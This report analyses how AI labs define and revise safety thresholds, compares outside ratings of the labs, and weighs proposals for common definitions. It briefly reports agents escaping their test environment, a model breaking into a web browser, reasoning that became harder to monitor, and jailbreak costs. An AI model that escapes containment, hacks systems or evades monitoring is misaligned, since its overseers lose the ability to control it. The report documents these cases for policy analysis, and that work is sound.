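| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | The company's progress | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Models as of 15 July | Plausibly crossed |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | One model | Not met, but uncertain |
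| 10 November | Second amendment | Expected models and overall rate of progress | Met |

The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true. Suppose Anthropic was progressing at 1.8 times its baseline rate with Mythos 5.2 and expected its next models to raise that to 2.3. It could reasonably say on 9 November that the current model hadn't doubled its rate of progress, and on 10 November that it expected a doubling. Under the February wording, the second statement would have been harder to justify, because Anthropic would have needed to find that a particular model could compress two years of progress into one.

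Anthropic reported in the system card that the model hadn't met the threshold and in the prospectus that the company had, so a customer who read only the card or an investor who read only the prospectus would have missed the difference. Anthropic did say in the card that it planned to publish more soon about overall trends. When Zinner checked Anthropic's newsroom and policy page after the filing, neither had a separate announcement of the determination.

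Some critics thought Anthropic should have reached this conclusion earlier. Mowshowitz objected to the judgement in the Mythos 5.2 card, citing METR's estimate from a few days before. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

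The 10 November determination didn't settle this dispute, because Anthropic based it on expectations rather than observations of current models. The determination came almost four months late if the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but it was early if METR's lower estimates are closer to the truth. The public can't tell which is right, because METR was also unable to publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

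The wording of the prospectus also changed. In the first version, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. By 10 November it had removed a sentence saying that none of its current models had been designated as exceeding the threshold. The removal doesn't mean that Anthropic had designated one, since the new determination didn't depend on current models.

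### Why labs change their terms

OpenAI's main reason for replacing tests is sound. If it kept saturated tests only to allow comparison with earlier results, its system cards would have long tables of near-perfect scores and little information about new dangers.

Anthropic says it abandoned fixed levels because they proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory study that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and Anthropic says stronger models are available before such studies finish.

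Anthropic also dropped the levels because it thought one company alone might be unable to provide some safeguards for very capable models, and it said it preferred to restructure its policy before reaching that point. It could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to satisfy, but thought that would undermine the policy's purpose. This explanation is reasonable, though it means the terms changed partly because the old ones would have been hard to meet. Comparing Anthropic's commitments over time therefore involves checking what it will do at each level of danger, as well as whether it thinks the danger has risen.

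Slow research also explains why Anthropic might want to rely on forecasts. Models released in November reflect months of earlier work, so a lab that waits for their benchmark scores to confirm a faster trend may act too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if the lab publishes it, whereas they can check an observed rate against released models.

### How a bridge study works

A bridge study runs the same models under the old method and the new one. It lets a lab improve a test without losing the connection with earlier results. For example:

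| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | Not run |
| Model 2 | 90% | 50% |
| Model 3 | Not run | 65% |

Model 2's result on the new test shows that Model 3 improved on Model 2. Without that result, Model 3 would look worse than both of its predecessors.

Estimating how Model 3 would have done on the old test takes one more step. Simply adding its 15-point gain to 90% would give an impossible 105%. One common approach uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Model 2 has odds of 1 on the new test (0.50/0.50), and Model 3 has odds of 1.86 (0.65/0.35). If their odds would differ by the same ratio on the old test, then

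old-test odds for Model 3 = (0.90/0.10) × 1.86 ≈ 16.7,

which corresponds to a score of about 94%.

A single shared model can't show whether that assumption is right, because the new test might reward a skill that Model 3 has and Model 2 lacks. Running three or four models on both tests would be better, especially if their abilities varied widely. If the ratios were similar for every pair of models, the lab could link the two series with some confidence. If they weren't, it should say that the new test measures something different and start a new series.

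Scores can also differ by chance. A score of 60% on 200 independent questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a four-point change between two methods may not reflect a real difference. The lab can reduce this problem by repeating the runs. If both methods use the same questions, the lab can also publish how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Labs already sometimes report results for the same model under both the old and new versions of a test. Anthropic ran both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 under the old and new set-ups of the Virology Capabilities Test, so readers know that the two models' order changed. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September, it published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix and noted the change in the main card. This gives readers at least one model they can use to link the two sets of results. METR's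 estimates for the same versions of GPT-4 under both versions of its time horizon provide a similar link.

A bridge study depends on the shared model staying the same. If a lab uses a later version of an older model, as OpenAI may do in its comparison tables, a change in the score could come from the model, the test or both. The lab would need to keep the original weights, settings and safeguards, or at least state which version it used. It should also make the comparison before retiring the old test, because once every available model scores near 100%, the scores differ too little to link the two tests.

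Labs can apply the same idea to thresholds by judging one model under both the old and the new wording. In July, Anthropic could have said whether its latest models met both the February definition of accelerated AI research and the new one. That would have required judgement, because neither definition can be checked with a single test score. But readers in November would have known how much of the change from "not met" to "met" came from faster progress and how much from the new definition.

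## What have outside comparisons of the labs found?

Few people have time to compare the labs' documents themselves, so many rely on ratings by outside groups. Three of the main ratings put Anthropic ahead of the other large AI labs but rank the rest differently. One measures what a lab's policy promises, another how responsibly the lab behaves overall, and the third how much it discloses.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

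Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. The criteria have different weights, but their four groups (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance) count equally.

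Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company for each criterion would score 54%, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The STREAM comparison of test reports also found that companies could improve a lot this way.

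These scores measure whether a company has made firm, detailed written promises. A company gets credit for a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. The study doesn't score whether companies keep their promises. It notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company's framework committed it to sharing test results.

METR mapped the same twelve companies' policies without scoring them and found that all twelve cover accountability. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave the companies a median score of 20% for governance and 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy addressed the subject, while SaferAI scored how fully it did.

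### Grading the labs

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June, each grading only the domains they knew well. Each chose how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

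On a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F overall. OpenAI's letter grade is C in the main table but C+ in the text. The table seems to round scores down, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

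The index is meant to judge conduct as well as disclosure, but most of its evidence comes from public documents and the companies' own answers to a survey. The institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told business readers that the index was more useful for judging how a vendor is run than for ranking products.

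### Scoring transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Many of these, such as the sources of training data, the water used in training and the number of users, have little to do with catastrophic risk. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

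The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The study describes this as a decline in transparency, but much of the drop came from changes to the index. Four of the 13 companies were new, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their arrival accounts for about half of the 17-point drop. The researchers also replaced many indicators and made some harder to satisfy.

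Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A better measure of the trend would score the same nine companies in both years on the indicators that hadn't changed.

### Do the ratings agree?

The table ranks five labs against one another in these ratings and in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). Scores are in brackets.

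| Lab | Stelling and colleagues, frameworks, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Wan and colleagues, transparency, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (34%) | 1 | 1 | 1 (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 2 | 3 | 2 (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the transparency index) | 4 (20%) | 3 | 2 | 3 (2.01) |
| Meta | 3 (21%) | 5 | 4 | 4 (1.32) |
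| xAI | 5 (16%) | 4 | 5 (14) | 5 (0.65) |

The five labs form ten pairs, and any two of these rankings put at least eight of those pairs in the same order. Two random rankings would agree on five on average. But the ratings aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for one of the six domains. All the raters also rely heavily on the same public documents, which gives labs that publish a lot an advantage in every ranking.

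Whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends mainly on the criteria. SaferAI gave Meta credit for describing specific threat scenarios and for detailed commitments to monitor models after release. It marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in ratings that also count safety research and model cards. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues.

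Anthropic's first place in SaferAI's study also depends on how much weight governance gets. If SaferAI had left governance out and averaged the other three groups, OpenAI would have led Anthropic 33% to 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind would have tied at 23%.

xAI's fall below Meta happened between two editions of the same index. In those seven months the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time. The reviewers criticized it for reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children, so part of the fall may reflect worse conduct, but the published grades don't separate this from the changes in method.

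The dates also affect how to read Anthropic's ratings. SaferAI scored its policy of May 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic had replaced that policy, and one of the institute's reviewers said its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the institute's best grade for a safety framework, a B-. Stanford CRFM's transparency index, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), is older still in one sense, because the flagship models it scored included Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3.

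It's hard to tell how much individual raters agreed. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' grades confidential, and an average of C could come from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. But its researchers revised the scores together until few disagreements remained, so the final scores don't show how often people scoring separately would have agreed.

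### Why disclosure isn't safety

A lab can disclose a lot about a dangerous model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes in detail how the model broke into a web browser. Leaving this out would have made OpenAI less transparent without making Astra any worse at hacking.

A high total score can also hide a lack of disclosure about risks. Only five of the transparency index's 100 indicators are in its risks category, so a company could disclose nothing in that category and still score 95, the same as IBM.

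Disclosure can still help reduce risk, because outsiders can find mistakes in what a lab publishes, as METR did in Anthropic's February risk report. Disclosure also makes estimates of risk more reliable, though the new estimates may be higher than the ones readers had before.

Reports by outside evaluators have the same limit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, some by labs and some by outside testers, and scored each one 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine kinds of background information. The average score was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes who chose the evaluators and who paid them.

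Only three of the 20 reports gave details of how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human baseline, not the main evaluators. A low score means only that readers can't rule out bias among the evaluators. A report could get full marks for explaining openly why nobody had reviewed it.

Staufer and colleagues found little outside pressure for better disclosure. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for disclosures about integrity and two for disclosures about access. The 2026 safety index, which included direct questions to labs about their financial ties to evaluators, concluded that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limited the evaluators' independence.

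Reports from the same company can differ a lot. In the audit study, the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 points, so rating the company on only one of them could have placed it near the top or near the bottom.

### Why longer cards can be harder to compare

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a piece in the newsletter Free Systems. The cards contained about 476,000 words, which would take more than 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute. They average about 21,600 words each, but the newsletter gives an average of 30,700 for "system cards", presumably because it leaves out the shorter model cards.

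Length matters much more because labs don't all answer the same questions in the same order. Some cards in the collection concentrate on capability benchmarks and others on safety tests or the model's behaviour. Labs also add tests of their own, often for good reasons, and this can make their cards harder to compare even as the labs become more transparent. Suppose two labs each report 20 tests, eight of which they share, and later each report 60 and share ten. Readers can then make two more comparisons, but the share of each lab's tests that also appear in the other's card has fallen from two in five to one in six.

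To make the labs' disclosures easier to compare, Free Systems summarised the main findings for each model on a short card. By the end of November, its *Model Cards* covered 28 models from nine labs and let users compare them. The cards save a lot of reading, but they can't make the underlying tests match. Scores may look more comparable on the cards than in the original documents, where the labs had room to explain their methods.

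*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a database that traces each score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule. It covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which test general ability as well as safety. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The researchers found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Without that information, readers can't check whether two scores came from the same method. The omissions don't make a score wrong, and some of the missing information may exist in documents the database doesn't cover.

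Few scores have had an outside check, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. When several organizations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That rate may not apply to the other scores, because people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the original result. But it is high enough that a small lead based on one lab's own figure deserves little weight.

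### Who is behind the ratings, and how have labs responded?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issues it grades. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

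These are two of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, the two together could change a company's score by up to 0.14 points. That is more than the 0.02 points that separated OpenAI from a C+, but too little to explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The actual effect depends on weights that the reviewers didn't publish.

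SaferAI aims to make AI companies more accountable, according to a statement quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. It discloses that it helped G42 write the framework that came third in SaferAI's ranking. G42's rank may simply show that a company does well when it writes a policy with the scorer's criteria in mind.

Academics at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley produced the transparency index. One of its lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had already finalized the scores, and another researcher reviewed Klyman's work. The audit study's two lead researchers received stipends from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

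Not all labs cooperate with outside comparisons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 safety survey, and the other four companies didn't. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among the companies that didn't submit one, so the researchers compiled the information themselves.

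Refusing to take part can lower a company's score, since companies that wrote their own transparency reports generally scored higher. Open companies' greater willingness to take part probably explains some of that gap. Anthropic did not submit a report but still scored higher than OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all did.

### What can outsiders do without common definitions?

Outsiders can match each lab's terms with the nearest equivalents at other labs. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) puts Anthropic's "capability thresholds", Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" and OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" in one row of a table. This helps readers find the relevant part of each policy, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the levels were equally dangerous.

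Outsiders can also run public tests themselves. The safety index, for example, uses results from benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM Safety, which tests different companies' models on the same questions. That removes many differences in method, but the tests are fairly easy. One of the index's reviewers described passing them as "basic functionality", and some companies with good scores also faced lawsuits over users' deaths. The models' training data may also have included the public questions. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Outsiders usually can't test unreleased models or versions that lack safeguards, which matter most for some of the worst risks.

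Finally, outsiders can decline to fill in a cell of a comparison table when the labs' results aren't comparable. In a table comparing Astra with Claude Mythos 5.1, the virology row could give a range for Astra and a single score for Mythos. The cyberattack ratings row should say "not comparable", because Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

A lab that publishes nothing needs a different label, such as "not disclosed". Otherwise labs could avoid a bad result by staying silent. Suppose Lab A scores 3.0 in four of an index's six domains and publishes nothing about the other two, while Lab B scores 2.5 in all six. Lab A averages 2.0 and ranks below Lab B if the index counts blanks as zero, but averages 3.0 and ranks above Lab B if the index ignores them. An accurate table would leave the two labs unranked and give Lab A a range, from 2.0 with zeros in both missing domains to 3.4 with an A+ in both.

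## Who could set common definitions, and should they?

Outside raters can mark two results as "not comparable", but they can't make labs measure the same thing. Someone would have to write common definitions and get the labs to use them. Several public bodies have some of the power to do this, three of the largest labs want to set up their own body, and Congress is considering several bills. There is a good case for a public body to define basic terms such as "incident" and "severe harm", and a weaker one for it to dictate which tests labs run.

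### Public bodies

California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year, but only the Legislature can change them. The state's Office of Emergency Services has more influence over the term "critical safety incident" because it decides whether an event qualifies, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. If the office published its reasons, labs would gradually learn which events qualify. SB 53 also lets the office accept reports made under a federal standard at least as strict as its own, so a federal definition could largely replace California's.

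Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early choices to shape how it manages AI risks for years. Those choices include how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. They may also spread to states with similar laws, such as New York and Illinois.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by running its own evaluations. But Martino Lena argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. The Code of Practice lists the points at which labs must disclose information, but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Lena's argument slightly understates the EU's powers, because the AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold and replace a code it finds inadequate with common rules, though for now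 the Commission relies on the Code.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, but Congress hasn't given it the power to impose definitions on labs. Still, the federal government seems to be applying some definition of "too dangerous". ARI (2026), a Washington advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria", which labs can't design their tests around.

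Formal standards bodies have the most experience writing definitions, but they work slowly. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a vocabulary for AI in 2022 and a standard for managing AI within organizations in 2023. Neither defines how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. European standards bodies could have more effect, because the AI Act lets labs rely on the Code only until an official European standard replaces it.

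### The labs' own bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its goals included promoting safety standards and best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). The Forum originally defined frontier models as those that exceeded the abilities of the most advanced existing models, ITBusiness.ca reported. Taken literally, that definition excludes a model that only equals the best existing one. The Seoul commitments, which the same four companies signed the next year, would include it. The Forum relies on voluntary cooperation, so it can recommend a definition but can't make labs use it.

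Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, The Information reported on 24 September 2026 in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had confirmed nine days earlier that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

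According to the report covered in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the Authority would write rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release, certify auditors, and specify how labs should carry out their existing promises. It would also set the criteria for which models need an assessment, in effect defining "frontier model". The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself, or how it would share that work with CAISI.

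The plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. By law, most firms that sell securities to the public have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules. The Authority would have no such legal backing, and the labs hadn't explained how it would enforce its standards, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The labs had originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

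The labs' leaders disagree about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers an international forum led by the United States. But all three want a single body to set standards and certify compliance, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

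### Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July to create uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from SB 53 but changes some important terms.

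| Term | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Theft of model weights | An incident only if it causes death or injury | Always an incident |
| Loss of control | An incident only if it causes death or injury | Always an incident, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control" |
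| Substantial modification | Large developers explain their own rule | A change in deployment that makes a new risk assessment necessary; an official must set criteria within 180 days |
| Capability thresholds | Each large developer sets its own | Same |

The changes to incident reporting would have mattered in 2026. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, but OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, which could reasonably count as a loss of control. The spending test would also cover some companies that California's revenue test excludes. A start-up with $40 million in revenue last year and $15 million over the two years before would count as large if it had spent $2 billion developing AI.

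The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, to be reviewed every year, and prescribe the format of reports. That official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. A dangerous model that takes 1.6×10^26 operations to train today would take 0.8×10^26 next year, and the law would no longer cover it unless Congress lowered the threshold.

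Common formats wouldn't guarantee common methods either. Under the bill, independent organizations would assess the largest developers, and each would propose its own benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary to approve. If one organization assessed OpenAI and another assessed Google, their assessments might be hard to compare for the same reasons that system cards are now. The legal test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't specify how to weigh them.

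Other proposals are less developed:

- Senate negotiators want to require AI companies to take reasonable care and to let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would override state AI laws.
- A bipartisan group in the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, with mandatory safety frameworks and incident reporting. It would let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors are still seeking advice on the text, according to Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
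- OpenAI proposed in June that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026), in an annotated critique, notes that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". It could also give national force to the gaps in those laws, including the labs' freedom to write their own thresholds.

Eleven AI bills in Congress cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Definitions may be part of the difficulty, since CSIS found that disagreements about key terms and scope have held up legislation before.

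### The case for common definitions

The main argument is that labs shouldn't write the definitions others use to judge them. A lab that is about to cross one of its own thresholds has a financial reason to reword it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change it made to its thresholds in 2026, but readers would find the changes easier to trust if someone with nothing to gain had approved them.

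Common definitions also make it possible to prove a lab wrong. For example, SecureBio could check OpenAI's virology score for Astra because both used the same test. If a lab says only that its model gives novices no "meaningful" help, no test result can clearly contradict that claim.

Vague terms make the law harder to enforce. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model that could cause "severe" harm, and the lab releases one that criminals use in a cyberattack that does $5 billion in damage. The lab could argue that it understood "severe" to mean hundreds of billions of dollars, the figure OpenAI uses. It would have a much weaker defence if its framework had said "$1 billion", so the law gives labs a reason to be vague.

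Labs would benefit from common definitions too. From 2027, a lab that discovers a possible incident may have to check it against rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, which set different deadlines. ARI wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum standards. If those standards also governed decisions to block a release, labs would know in advance what they had to show.

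### Could definitions freeze weak tests?

The most common objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave society exposed to serious harm. An international standard often takes about three years to write. METR has estimated that the length of tasks models can complete is growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold before the standard came out.

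This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against defining what counts as one incident, since that question doesn't get easier as models improve. Legislators can also require regular reviews. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Reviews help less when officials can move a threshold in only one direction.

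### Would labs optimize for the number?

If every lab had to publish the same measure, each would have a reason to improve its score by the easiest method. A lab might train its model on a fixed set of jailbreaks until the model resisted 99% of them, while still resisting only 90% of new ones. The published score would then be a poor measure of the model's safety. A testing body can limit this by keeping its questions secret and replacing them often, but that costs money and makes results harder to compare over time.

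Letting labs choose their own measures has a similar problem. Suppose two labs are equally safe, and there are ten reasonable measures of safety, each independently as likely to favour one lab as the other. The chance that each lab leads on at least one measure is 99.8% (1 − 2 × 0.5^10), in which case both can truthfully advertise that they are ahead. A common measure at least prevents labs from choosing after seeing the results, and a small set of common measures would be harder to game than a single one.

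### Would detailed reports help attackers?

Publishing how testers broke a safeguard could help someone else break it, but publishing a definition rarely carries this risk. For example, a rule that a "universal" jailbreak must work on all eight test questions doesn't reveal how to jailbreak anything. Labs can also send sensitive evidence to a regulator and publish a summary, as the EU's Code allows. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set standards for how labs justify their redactions, so that a lab couldn't hide an embarrassing result just by calling it sensitive.

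But some of the risk comes from comparability itself, because attackers can use a fair comparison of safeguards to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI's published figure of $58 for the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 is useful to both customers and criminals. Giving the lab time to fix a weakness before publication reduces this problem. A regulator that held unredacted reports from every lab would also be an attractive target for hackers, so it would need good security.

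### Who would the rules favour?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Even a fair rule can favour large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams they would need. Jay Obernolte's office argues that the FRONTIER Act protects smaller companies by covering only developers that spend heavily on AI. That exemption addresses the cost for small firms, but not how the rules are written.

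Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, have a stronger complaint. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can count how often customers misuse it, while an open-weight developer usually can't see what people do with their copies. If safety were measured by the share of misuse detected, an open-weight developer would score badly however careful it was. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the Standards Authority's first round of assessments. They would avoid the burden at first, but if their models later met the criteria, they might have to follow definitions they hadn't helped to write.

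A public agency can reduce this problem because it usually has to publish a draft rule and consider comments from anyone, as the FRONTIER Act would require. Large labs would still have more people to write comments. The experts also come from a small pool. Among those who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. These moves don't make their advice wrong, but a regulator should publish its reasoning so that outsiders can check it for bias.

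### When does cooperation become collusion?

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). An agreement on how to count incidents would be easier to defend than one on the pace of development, since it wouldn't limit what anyone can build or sell. But shared definitions could lead to an agreement that does restrict supply, such as one not to release any model above a certain score.

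The way the labs cooperate also affects their antitrust risk. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been in talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination. A 2004 federal law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust damages if their procedures are open, balance different interests and include a right of appeal. A body that three labs designed among themselves might not qualify, and even if it did, the law would protect the body, not the companies that take part.

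Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Roll Call notes a partial precedent in a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. However, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. The antitrust problem mostly disappears if a government agency writes the definitions after hearing from the labs, because the labs then don't have to agree among themselves.

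### Making labs disclose their choices

Martino Lena proposes a compromise for the EU. The AI Office would publish a taxonomy, or structured list, of the points at which a lab must make a judgement that science can't settle, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Labs would state what they decided at each point and why. The Office could see which labs consistently made unusual decisions and challenge their reasons, but it wouldn't tell labs what to decide.

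Martino Lena describes three decisions that a lab could defend but that current rules don't require it to identify as choices. The first is OpenAI's treatment of refused questions. The second is its release of Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's own alignment and said it wouldn't accept a further loss of monitorability. The third is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Amodei committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

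The proposal would work best for choices with a few known options. If every lab had to state whether it counted refusals as right, counted them as wrong or left them out, readers would know which scores they could compare. If labs also had to publish the number of refusals, readers could often convert one kind of score into another. The Office could start with public documents, without waiting for the labs.

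A taxonomy would work less well where a lab can give a vague answer. OpenAI's one-line description of its elicitation methods, for example, would be no more informative in an official list. Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to set a standard for what a good justification looks like, but without a minimum level of detail, the Office would have trouble rejecting an empty justification. A taxonomy would also let two labs use "incident" in different senses, as long as both explained themselves. A patient researcher could work with those explanations, but they wouldn't be enough for someone who wants to compare yearly totals.

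The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has drafted recommendations for what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace (one works for the Partnership and the other has it as a client) say reports should contain information that could affect a reader's decisions. They distinguish comparability, which requires standard topics and formats, from consistency, which requires a company to use the same methods and boundaries from year to year.

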